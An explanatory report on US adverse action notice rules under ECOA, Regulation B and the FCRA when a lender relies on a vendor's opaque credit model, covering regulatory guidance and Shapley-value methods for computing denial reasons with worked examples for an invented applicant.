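# Explaining credit denials when the lender uses another company's model

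## The duty to give reasons and the companies behind a credit decision

In the United States, a lender that refuses a consumer's credit application must tell the applicant the specific main reasons in a document called an adverse action notice. This duty comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and interprets Regulation B. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires further disclosures when the lender used a credit report or score.

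A loan officer who reads an application and denies it can meet this duty from memory. The duty is harder to meet when the decision rests on a statistical model that another company, a vendor, built and runs, and that the lender cannot inspect.

### One refused application

Suppose Ruth asks a regional bank for a $5,000 personal loan. Her application lists her income, employer and time in the job. The bank then buys her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people borrow and repay. The three dominant bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Proprietary algorithms turn these files into credit scores, and Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025) notes that many consumers do not understand how their conduct affects their scores.

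The bank sends the form and the file to a vendor that built a model for it. The model takes in factors such as time in the job and late payments, and produces a single number, the score. The score comes with a few reason codes, which are short standard labels for the factors that lowered it. Ruth's score is below the cutoff the bank has chosen to divide approvals from refusals. The bank's software looks up a phrase for each code, inserts the phrases into a template and mails the letter.

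No company in this chain has all the information needed to explain the refusal. The bureau holds Ruth's borrowing record but never saw her form and had no part in the decision. The vendor knows how the model weighs each factor. The bank has the form, the file, the cutoff, the score and the reason codes, but it trusts that the codes match what the model did with her application. The bank then sends Ruth two or three phrases under its own name, though it knows less than the vendor about how they were produced.

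### What the lender must tell her

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1691(d), a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can send written reasons to everyone it refuses or notify them of their right to ask for reasons. If an applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must provide the reasons within another 30 days. Either way, the statement must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action includes denying credit, revoking it, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. Lenders that handled 150 applications or fewer in the previous year may give their reasons orally. The duty falls on the "creditor", and the courts decide how far that term covers vendors.

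Regulation B, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons for the action. A lender cannot satisfy this requirement by citing its internal standards or policies, or by telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The second restriction is a particular problem for Ruth's bank, because the score and the cutoff are what it knows first-hand. The bank has to find out what led to the score.

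The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the agency's official interpretation of its own rule, requires the reasons for a credit denial to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a scoring system produced the denial, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If a lender refuses an applicant because of the age of her car, it must name the age of the car, even if she cannot see what that has to do with repaying debts.

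The comments are less strict on other points. They set no number of reasons, though they advise that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. They also allow the lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against her, so the notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This makes the notice easier to write, but a lender in the bank's position still needs somebody to work out which factors were the principal ones, and that depends on how the model treated them. *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* (Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues, 2023) advises lawyers that a lender must be able to identify a model's inputs and understand how the model used them to reach its result.

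Many lenders combine a score with human judgment, and the comments require the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed. Suppose the bank refuses everyone below 130, approves everyone above 150 and sends the rest to an underwriter. If Ruth scores 100, her reasons must come from the scoring system. If she scores 140 and the underwriter refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages, because the score alone did not decide the application. An applicant who passes the scoring stage and then fails a separate human review must get the reviewer's reasons, even if the model used the same facts. Some systems also refuse applicants automatically for a specific item, such as bankruptcy, and the lender must then disclose that item. The lender therefore needs a record of the route each application took, as well as the codes.

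The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample letters with a checklist of reasons for denial, such as "Length of employment" and "Bankruptcy". A lender that uses these forms properly satisfies the requirement to give reasons, but each reason must be accurate, not just the closest entry on the list. For example, a lender that considers references from banks but not finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it never used. If no entry fits, the lender must add one.

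Regulation B lets another company send the notice. The lender is then not liable for that company's mistakes, provided the lender gave it accurate information on time and keeps reasonable procedures to prevent them. This protection is written for cases where the lender supplies information to the company sending the notice, but in Ruth's case the vendor supplies information to the bank.

### What the credit reporting law adds

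The FCRA applies when a lender bases a refusal wholly or partly on a consumer report, which in Ruth's case is the bureau's file on her. Under section 1681m of the U.S. Code, the lender must then name the bureau, tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it, and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores, the date, the source and the "key factors". The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines these as all the relevant elements or reasons that lowered the individual's score, in order of their effect. The lender may list at most four, or five if the number of recent inquiries (requests by lenders to see the file) is a further factor.

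A notice can therefore carry two similar lists, one of the key factors behind the credit score and one of the principal reasons for the lender's decision. Lenders asked to print a single list when the two coincide, but the Federal Reserve Board refused in *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011). The Board, which wrote Regulation B before the CFPB existed, pointed out that a lender may deny credit because of income, employment or residency, which may be unrelated to the credit score. In its comments, the CFPB likewise holds that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

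The difference matters for vendor models because, according to the Board, a score built for one lender falls outside the credit score disclosure if it draws on anything besides bureau data. The vendor's model uses Ruth's time in her job, which came from her form, so the bank does not have to show her the score or its range. If the model had also used an ordinary bureau score as an input, the bank would have to disclose that bureau score and its key factors. Ruth could then get a careful explanation of a bureau score that played a small part, while the principal reasons under ECOA would be her only explanation of the vendor's score, which decided her application.

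One commenter asked the Board whether a lender may copy the key factors a bureau supplies without checking them. The Board replied that the lender remains responsible for the disclosure but could rely on the bureau's factors, because the bureau is best placed to identify what affected its score. This is the closest the older rules come to approving reliance on another company's reasons, but the exchange concerned only the FCRA's list of key factors for a credit score bought from a bureau.

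Ruth may not learn more by asking the other companies herself. Under § 1681g, a bureau that distributes a score developed by another company doesn't have to explain it further, only tell the consumer how to contact the developer. If a lender relied on information from an outside source other than a bureau, § 1681m entitles an applicant who asks in writing within 60 days only to "the nature of the information". Dankworth and colleagues interpret this as the type of information, not necessarily its source.

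### Why Congress wanted reasons

The original ECOA of 1974 prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status but did not require lenders to give reasons. The 1976 amendments added this duty and also prohibited discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin and age. The duty came from the Senate bill, and the House bill had no equivalent. The committee that reconciled the two bills tightened the Senate's wording to require that a statement of reasons give the specific reasons, and it exempted the smallest lenders from the paperwork.

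*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, opens with the Senate committee's two purposes for requiring lenders to explain credit denials. The first was to deter discrimination, since lenders would know they had to explain a refusal. The second was to teach rejected applicants what weakened their credit standing, such as a short residence in the area, a recent change of employment or overextended finances.

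A third purpose of giving reasons is to make people's existing rights under the FCRA more effective, as the general counsel of the federal Office of Consumer Affairs argued in a memorandum of March 12, 1976. The memorandum is in the White House's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the file staff compiled for President Ford before he signed the bill. Someone who knows why a lender refused her can more easily check whether the bureau's information is accurate and have it corrected. The general counsel also addressed the complaint that written notices would burden lenders, and judged the extra cost negligible because nearly all of them already had to send a notice under the FCRA.

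All three purposes require the reasons to be true. Deterrence also requires that whoever has to explain the decision knows the real grounds for it and would be embarrassed to write them down. If Ruth's bank doesn't know the grounds, the prospect of having to explain the decision does little to restrain it. The vendor could know them, but it doesn't sign the denial letters.

The later comments fit poorly with the aim of educating applicants. The Senate's examples all state what was wrong, such as a short residence or a recent job change. The comments let a lender name the factor without saying what was wrong with it. An applicant can guess that "length of residence" means her residence was too short, but she can't make a similar guess from "type of occupation", an entry in the sample letter for scoring systems, and it is hard to see what she would learn from it.

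### A scorecard worked by hand

The oldest kind of scoring model is a points table, or scorecard, which is simple enough to show how a lender turns a score into reasons for a denial. Suppose the vendor's model for Ruth's bank is a scorecard with four factors and a cutoff of 130. All figures here are invented.

| Factor | Points available | Ruth's record | Ruth's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record, last two years | No late payments 70; one 45; two or more 20 | One late payment | 45 |
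| Card balances as a share of limits | Under 30% 60; 30–70% 40; over 70% 15 | 82% | 15 |
| Time in current job | Over five years 50; one to five 35; under one 15 | Eight months | 15 |
| Recent inquiries | None or one 40; two or three 25; four or more 10 | Three | 25 |

Ruth has 100 points and misses the cutoff by 30. Her lowest points are for balances and the job, but these aren't necessarily the two principal reasons for her denial, because the factors have different maximums and most applicants may do poorly on some of them. Identifying the principal reasons requires comparing her with another applicant, real or constructed, called the reference.

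The CFPB's comments describe two acceptable reference groups for choosing the reasons for a denial. A lender may average the points on each factor for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the cutoff, then pick the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. It may instead use the averages of all applicants. Either way, the lender subtracts Ruth's points on each factor from the group's average. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either of these two.

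| Factor | Ruth | Average just above cutoff | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 45 | 50 | 5 | 62 | 17 |
| Card balances | 15 | 33 | 18 | 44 | 29 |
| Time in job | 15 | 29 | 14 | 28 | 13 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 20 | −5 | 29 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 132 | 32 | 163 | 63 |

Ruth's two reasons for refusal depend on which applicants she is compared with. If she is compared with applicants who barely passed, the reasons are her card balances (18 points behind) and time in her job (14). If she is compared with all applicants, they are her card balances (29) and her payment record (17). The model, the application and the refusal are the same in both cases, and the arithmetic is correct each time.

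The lists differ because they compare Ruth with different groups. In this example, people who barely pass the cutoff tend to have a late payment or two, so Ruth's one late payment hardly separates her from them. It stands out among all applicants, many of whom pass easily. The gaps in the first list add up to 32 points, close to the 30 she was short, so that list is a fair account of what kept her from bare approval. The second list shows where she looks weak compared with all applicants. Regulation B accepts either list, and the applicant never learns which one she got, even though one would lead her to worry about her job and the other about paying on time.

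Neither list is a reliable guide to getting approved, either. A clean payment record would bring her score to 125, and a full year in the job would bring it to 120, both short of the cutoff. Getting her balances under 30 percent of her limits would bring it to 145.

The last step is to turn the factors into words. The vendor's system returns a reason code for each chosen factor, and the bank prints the matching phrase. The CFPB's first sample checklist includes "Length of employment" but has no entry for card balances as a share of limits. The nearest entry is "Excessive obligations in relation to income", and a hurried compliance department might well map the code to it. But this scorecard doesn't use income, so the bank would be giving a reason that played no part in the score, which is the mistake the appendix warns against.

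Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use "faithfulness" for the extent to which an explanation accurately represents a model's behavior for a particular input. They argue that both the text of the notice rules and the purposes behind them require it. A letter that blamed Ruth's recent inquiries would look ordinary, but it would be unfaithful by the first method, since she did better on that factor than the people who narrowly passed. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that the general requirement leaves choices open, so two reasonable tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. Ruth's two correct lists illustrate this, because whether a reason is faithful depends partly on whom she is compared with.

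The bank could check every code the vendor sends if it had the points table and either column of averages. With only a score of 100 and two codes, it cannot check either code or tell which reference the vendor used. It also cannot tell whether the averages came from the bank's own applicants or from an older group the vendor used to develop the model.

Scorecards are easier to explain because the points for one factor do not depend on any other, so the gaps can be read off the table. Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that machine-learning models may instead rely on complex relationships among their inputs. For example, eight months in a job might count heavily against someone with high balances but hardly at all against someone without debts. Because such a model has no fixed table of points, a vendor will usually need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model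 has run. The common form is a feature attribution, which gives each factor a share of the score. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to divide it. A lender with query access, meaning it can submit applications and see the scores but cannot inspect the model, can try some of these methods itself. A generative model, which produces text, can write a plausible reason for any refusal, including one it had no part in making.

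## What United States regulators have said about opaque and vendor models

Congress created the duty to give reasons in the 1970s, and the comparison methods in the CFPB's comments date from 1982. Since 2020, federal agencies have tried to explain, mostly through guidance, how these rules apply to models that a lender can't see into. Guidance sets out how an agency understands the law but doesn't add to it. The agencies have since withdrawn or replaced several of these documents, so a bank with an old compliance manual may be following outdated guidance.

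### The CFPB's 2020 post on flexibility

The CFPB's 2020 blog post *Innovation spotlight* encouraged lenders to try machine learning. The agency had earlier estimated that 26 million American adults had no record at the national credit bureaus and another 19 million had too little on file for a widely used model to score them. It hoped that models drawing on more data could help lenders assess some of these people. It thought that uncertainty about the law, including the rules on adverse action notices, might be discouraging lenders.

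To reassure lenders, the CFPB pointed to flexibility in the existing rules. A lender can name a factor without explaining its effect, and it can write new reasons for unfamiliar kinds of data. The agency thought this flexibility could help with models that rely on unintuitive relationships, provided that "the variables and key reasons are known".

That condition is a problem for Ruth's bank. The flexibility covers only how a lender words a reason, so it doesn't help a lender that can't work out what the reason was.

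The CFPB acknowledged uncertainty about how the 1982 methods apply to current models. It wanted to explore how accurate explanation methods are for deep learning and other complex models, and how a lender could describe unfamiliar data, or interactions between factors, in words an applicant would understand. The agency invited lenders to test answers to these questions under its innovation programs, two of which offered participants a legal safe harbor. It suggested that the results might support a change to Regulation B or its comments, but the comments still describe the same two methods.

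The post never had legal force. The CFPB has archived it and, in a banner added later, describes it as an incomplete account of the law and refers readers to Circular 2022-03. The agency has since withdrawn that circular.

### Circular 2022-03 and lenders that cannot identify their reasons

The CFPB's circulars were policy statements for the officials who enforce consumer financial law, including state attorneys general and bank regulators. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency said that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately.

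The agency drew a stronger conclusion from this in the banner on its old blog post, which said that ECOA and Regulation B do not let lenders use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons. On this reading, a rule about denial letters also limits which models a lender can use. A lender that can't explain denials based on a model has to get better information about the model or stop using it to deny credit.

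The circular was about models too complex to understand, but its logic also covers models whose vendors won't disclose how they work. The lender owes the applicant the same reasons in both cases, because the agency's argument doesn't depend on why the lender can't understand the model. Asking the vendor may not solve the problem. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), federal agencies including the CFPB observed that even the developer of an automated system sometimes doesn't understand its internal workings.

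The CFPB also warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Of all these documents, this footnote comes closest to describing the situation of Ruth's bank, which can't check its reason codes. However, the agency didn't specify how close an approximation has to be, or how much of a vendor's model a lender must see to validate it.

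### Circular 2023-03 and the sample reasons

The CFPB's next circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with lenders that can identify the reason for a denial but describe it badly. It said that a lender using AI or a complex model may not rely on the checklist in the sample forms when the listed reasons are inaccurate or not specific. The lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason, even if that reason would surprise the applicant.

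Much of this repeated the appendix to Regulation B, but the examples were new. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, the CFPB thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed her profession indicated her future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought.

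As a precedent for the shopping example, the agency cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit limited credit lines partly because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer who reads "purchasing history" on a notice could hardly guess this reason.

Industry critics objected that the CFPB was asking for more detail than its own model forms contain. The forms use short, general phrases, and the comments let a lender name a factor without explaining it. A lender could therefore argue that "purchasing history" names the factor and that the comments don't require further detail about the shops.

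The objection is weak for the profession example. Projected income and profession are different factors, so a notice citing projected income would be inaccurate no matter how detailed it was. The agency's sample letter for scoring systems lists "type of occupation", which would have been accurate, so the agency was not asking for more than its own form provides.

The objection is stronger against the shopping example, because "purchasing history" is true, though incomplete. The CFPB's best support is the appendix's rule about references, under which a lender that considers only bank references can't write "credit references". By the same reasoning, a model that penalizes purchases at pawn shops has not penalized purchasing history in general. But if a model uses 300 categories of spending and each one moves the score slightly, "purchasing history" might be the most accurate short description.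 The rules don't specify how finely a lender must divide its factors, and the CFPB hedged its example with "likely" and "as appropriate".

A lender using a vendor's model may have no say in how inputs are grouped into reason codes, because the vendor decides this when it designs the codes. If a code means only "purchasing history", the lender can't give a more specific reason without asking the vendor which purchases lowered the score.

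### What the withdrawal changed

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025, including both circulars, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew the 2022 circular that set up the circular system and an advisory opinion on how ECOA applies to existing accounts. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responded the next day with an article on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

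The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties to applicants, because the circulars had not created any. The CFPB noted in the 2023 circular that these documents were general statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements on outside parties and gave them no enforceable rights. Lenders' duties still depend on the statute, the rule and the comments, which the table compares with the main points of the circulars.

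| The CFPB's position in the circulars | What supports it now |
|---|---|
| Reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored | The comments, in nearly the same words |
| The nearest checklist entry is not enough if it is inaccurate | The appendix to Regulation B |
| A lender must disclose a factor even if it would surprise the applicant | The comments |
| The duty also covers unfavorable changes to an existing account | ECOA's definition of adverse action |
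| A complex model does not excuse the lender | ECOA's general duty, which has no exception for complex models |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | The word "specific", and the appendix's example of bank references |

The withdrawal gave lenders the most room on vague reasons. A lender that writes "purchasing history" today does not contradict any current CFPB document that discusses the phrase, and an applicant who sues would have to argue from the word "specific" and an analogy with bank references. The withdrawal changed less for opaque models, because the statute contains no exemption for lenders that don't understand their models. The warning about validating post-hoc explanations is a greater loss, because neither the statute nor the comments mention such methods. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but there is no official view on how they should check them.

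The withdrawal also removed a common reference point for many enforcers. State attorneys general and state regulators can enforce federal consumer financial laws, and some of these laws allow private suits. Among federal regulators, only the banking agencies can enforce these laws against banks and credit unions with $10 billion or less in assets. The CFPB had written the circulars partly to keep all these parties consistent, and each can now take its own view of how specific a reason must be.

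### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The CFPB later amended Regulation B. The amendment, which took effect on July 21, 2026, removed the effects test, under which a lender could be liable for a practice that was neutral on its face but fell more heavily on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. It kept the duty to send adverse action notices. Unlike the circulars, Regulation B is binding law, so this change has a legal effect that the 2025 withdrawal did not.

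The notice duty is the same, but the notices may now be less useful against discrimination. Suppose a bank's letters often cite type of occupation, and the occupations that lower an applicant's score in its model are mostly held by women. Under the effects test, that pattern could have helped build a case without proof of intent. Under the amended rule, an enforcer would need evidence that the bank treated women differently on purpose. If accurate, the letters would still show which factor to investigate.

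Federal Reserve officials have continued to raise concerns about this kind of factor, though such warnings put no new duty on lenders. In a speech on November 16, 2026, Governor Michael Barr listed dangers to consumer protection among the risks of AI, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Two days later, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

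PYMNTS also pointed out that the FCRA gives an applicant refused over her rental history fewer rights if the lender got that history directly from her landlord than if it came in a consumer report. ECOA's duty to give reasons applies either way, so for some applicants it is the main way to learn that rental history played a part.

### Bank supervision and vendor models

Banks also answer to supervisors, who examine how they manage risk. The main federal supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks. Their guidance covers vendors more directly than the CFPB's circulars did, but it is mainly about keeping banks sound and, unlike ECOA, doesn't apply to nonbank lenders.

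In June 2023 the three agencies issued joint guidance on third-party relationships. Its central principle is that a bank remains responsible for complying with the law, including consumer protection law, when it hires another company. The guidance covers planning, due diligence, the contract, monitoring and termination. It advises banks to consider negotiating for access to information and the right to audit. The agencies recognized that a bank may lack the bargaining power to get the terms it wants. They advised a bank in that position to understand what it is missing and consider whether it can manage the risk or should seek an alternative.

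Ruth's bank would do best to act on this advice before it signs the contract, because afterward it may have no right to the information or testing it needs. It could ask for the points table, the reference group and the method that produces the reason codes, or for an independent test of the codes if the vendor won't share those details. But the guidance doesn't have the force of law, and it sets no minimum level of access for a lender that has to explain denials.

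The agencies have separate guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank acts on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. From 2011 the standard text was SR 11-7, as the Federal Reserve called it, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly and the FDIC adopted in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC announced in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues.

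The new guidance covers how banks should develop, validate, monitor and govern models, including vendor products. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a summary of the guidance, reports that banks should generally validate a model before first using it. For vendor models, the bank or an outside party can do the validation, and the bank should monitor the model and document any customization. The OCC told banks that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, so the summary goes too far in describing validation of vendor models as required.

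Even a bank that follows the guidance closely could send inaccurate reasons. The OCC says validation includes checking the model's conceptual soundness and analyzing its outcomes. For a credit model, outcomes analysis would typically compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Ruth's vendor could pass that test with an excellent model and still attach the wrong reason codes to her score. The codes play no part in the prediction, so a bank would have to test them separately.

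The guidance also has gaps. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may matter to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. A small regional bank is probably more likely than a large one to buy its model from a vendor, and less likely to employ people who could test it. The guidance also excludes generative models and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores applications, but not a generative model that writes the denial letters.

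The American Banker opinion article *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports the decision not to apply the old framework to large language models but criticizes the agencies for putting nothing in its place. It also questions how much the label "guidance" means in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks about generative models. If so, banks will have to answer without knowing what the examiners want to see.

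When they issued the guidance, the agencies said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. According to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), an OCC report that spring listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title follows a recent executive order and refers to what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. The framework, which the OCC prepared with the help of AI, is mainly meant for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Credit decisions come first in its list of uses that examiners may review.

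Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks, and that banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves. Its purpose is to help examiners decide what to look at. Lawyers will probably study it anyway. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), presents it as a sign of what examiners may consider.

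The OCC suggests that banks could apply stricter controls where a failure could have more serious consequences, and that they may rank systems by consequences, autonomy and human oversight instead of technical sophistication. In the agency's example, a simple program that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A generative model that drafts denial letters falls somewhere between the two. It doesn't move money, but its output is a legal notice, and an error could mislead an applicant about why she was refused.

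Only brief parts of the framework bear on explaining denials. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, and acknowledges that complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. Explainability is one of several factors a bank may weigh when it ranks a system's risk. The framework also suggests that a bank may adapt its validation when it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. If the vendor changes its model the week after Ruth's refusal, the bank can no longer check the reasons in her adverse action notice by rerunning her application, unless the vendor has kept the old version and the bank knows which version scored her.

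Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, published a critique of the OCC's AI framework on November 23. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group argued that the framework fails to address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a denial could call its processes credible. His colleague Phillip Basil said the framework left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks, and was inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk.

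The text gives Basil some support. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk. Yet according to Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance section, the board and senior management "may establish an SI risk appetite". The two statements are compatible, but an examiner could reasonably wonder which approach the agency prefers. Under the same section, they may also take a role in assigning responsibility for AI systems.

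LeFlore's criticism accurately describes the framework, which mentions the difficulty of explaining outcomes only in general terms. But ECOA still applies in full, so banks still can't refuse people credit without giving reasons. In a separate report that month, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, which for most consumer applicants would largely restate a right they already have. It also called for independent audits of lending models, which neither Regulation B nor the supervisors' guidance requires. If those audits covered reason codes as well as scores, a bank like Ruth's would have some evidence that the codes were right, even if the vendor never showed it the model.

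## How reasons are computed from a model, and what the mathematics leaves open

In a machine-learning model, unlike in Ruth's scorecard, the effect of one factor can depend on another. When it does, part of a bad score is due to the two factors together. A notice lists factors one by one, so the company that writes the reason codes has to decide how to divide the joint part, and there is more than one defensible way to do that.

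### Sharing out a joint effect

Suppose the vendor replaces Ruth's scorecard with a model that predicts default, so a higher score is now worse. The reference is an approved applicant with low balances and ten years in her job. The table gives invented scores for the reference, Ruth, and two made-up applicants who each combine one of Ruth's values with one of the reference's.

| | Ten years in job | Eight months in job |
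|---|---|---|
| Low balances | 0 (reference) | 0.2 |
| High balances | 1.0 | 2.0 (Ruth) |

To explain the gap of 2.0, the vendor can change the reference's values to Ruth's one factor at a time. If it changes the balances first, they add 1.0 and the job then adds 1.0. If it changes the job first, the job adds 0.2 and the balances then add 1.8. Nothing in the model favors either order, so a natural compromise is to average the two results. Balances then account for 1.4 and the job for 0.6, which add up to the full 2.0.

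Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed this rule for adverse action notices. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. They derived the rule for two and three factors from first principles, then showed that it is a special case of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For a factor *k*, the Shapley value is

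$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *K* is the full set of factors and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *k*. In the credit version, *v(S)* is the score of an application that has the applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference's values for the rest. The bracket is the change in score when *k* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *k*. With four factors, the formula averages *k*'s effect over all 24 orders.

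The formula's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves again. No other rule has all four of these properties:

- **Dummy:** a player who never affects the result gets nothing.
- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Anonymity:** relabeling the players makes no difference to what each one gets.
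- **Linearity:** if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two.

The dummy property matters most for notices, because the CFPB's comments forbid a lender to cite a factor that its system did not score.

The theorem is about games, though, and to treat a credit model as a game, someone must decide what the score is when a factor is "absent". *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that researchers had made this decision in many ways, with very different results. The popular method SHAP, as its inventors defined it, uses the model's average output over people who have the same values as the applicant on the factors that are present. This can attribute part of the score to a factor the model ignores. In one of the paper's examples, the model's output is *y*², but in the data *x* = 5 occurs only together with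 *y* = 5. For a person with both values, the method attributes to *x* half of the 22.5 difference between that person's output and the average. A lender using this method might blame an applicant's occupation when the model had used only her income.

Sundararajan and Najmi instead proposed baseline Shapley, the version in Ruth's example. An absent factor takes its value from one fixed reference, so a factor that the model ignores always gets a share of zero. The shares now depend heavily on who the reference is.

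### The Wells Fargo procedure

In Nair and colleagues' procedure, a lender first groups related inputs into factors it can name to an applicant and picks an approved profile as the reference. It then computes each factor's baseline Shapley share of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score, and names the factors with the largest shares. The score is the log-odds of default, the scale on which lenders typically fit their models. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.

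The researchers tried the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten inputs modeled on credit bureau data. A neural network predicted default, and the imagined lender refused anyone whose risk exceeded 25 percent. The reference had the 75th-percentile value of every input and a predicted risk of 1.6 percent. The table shows how the gap between each of two refused applicants and the reference divides among five groups of inputs. A negative share means the group counted in the applicant's favor.

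| Group of inputs | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time since first credit product | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Past-due accounts and amounts | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Utilization | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The first applicant's notice would cite her short credit history and her inquiries. Her column shows zero for past-due accounts, although the model uses them, because neither she nor the reference had any.

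This reference is a questionable choice. On the log-odds scale, the first applicant was only 0.22 short of approval but 3.24 short of the reference, so nearly all of the gap that the method divided lay between a borderline applicant and an excellent one. The shares correctly explain why she scored worse than an excellent applicant, which isn't quite the same as why the lender refused her.

Nair and colleagues used it only as an illustration and left the choice to lenders. They reported that lenders commonly set the reference at or near the best values, but they thought a percentile such as the median was more reasonable. They also considered using the nearest profile that the lender would approve. This would show the applicant the smallest changes she needs for approval, but the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate, and a lender might struggle to explain why every customer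 has a different reference.

Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo researchers, later returned to the problem with Burakov in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They point out that the shares can add up exactly to the gap even when the reference is inappropriate. In their simulation, using a different set of passing applicants changed the leading reason.

Grouping the inputs can also change the reasons in a notice. Before Nair and colleagues grouped them, the second applicant's largest shares were for accounts at least 30 days late (31.3 percent) and the total amount past due (28.9 percent). In a notice with two reasons, both would have been that she was behind on her payments. With the inputs grouped, the second reason becomes her credit history.

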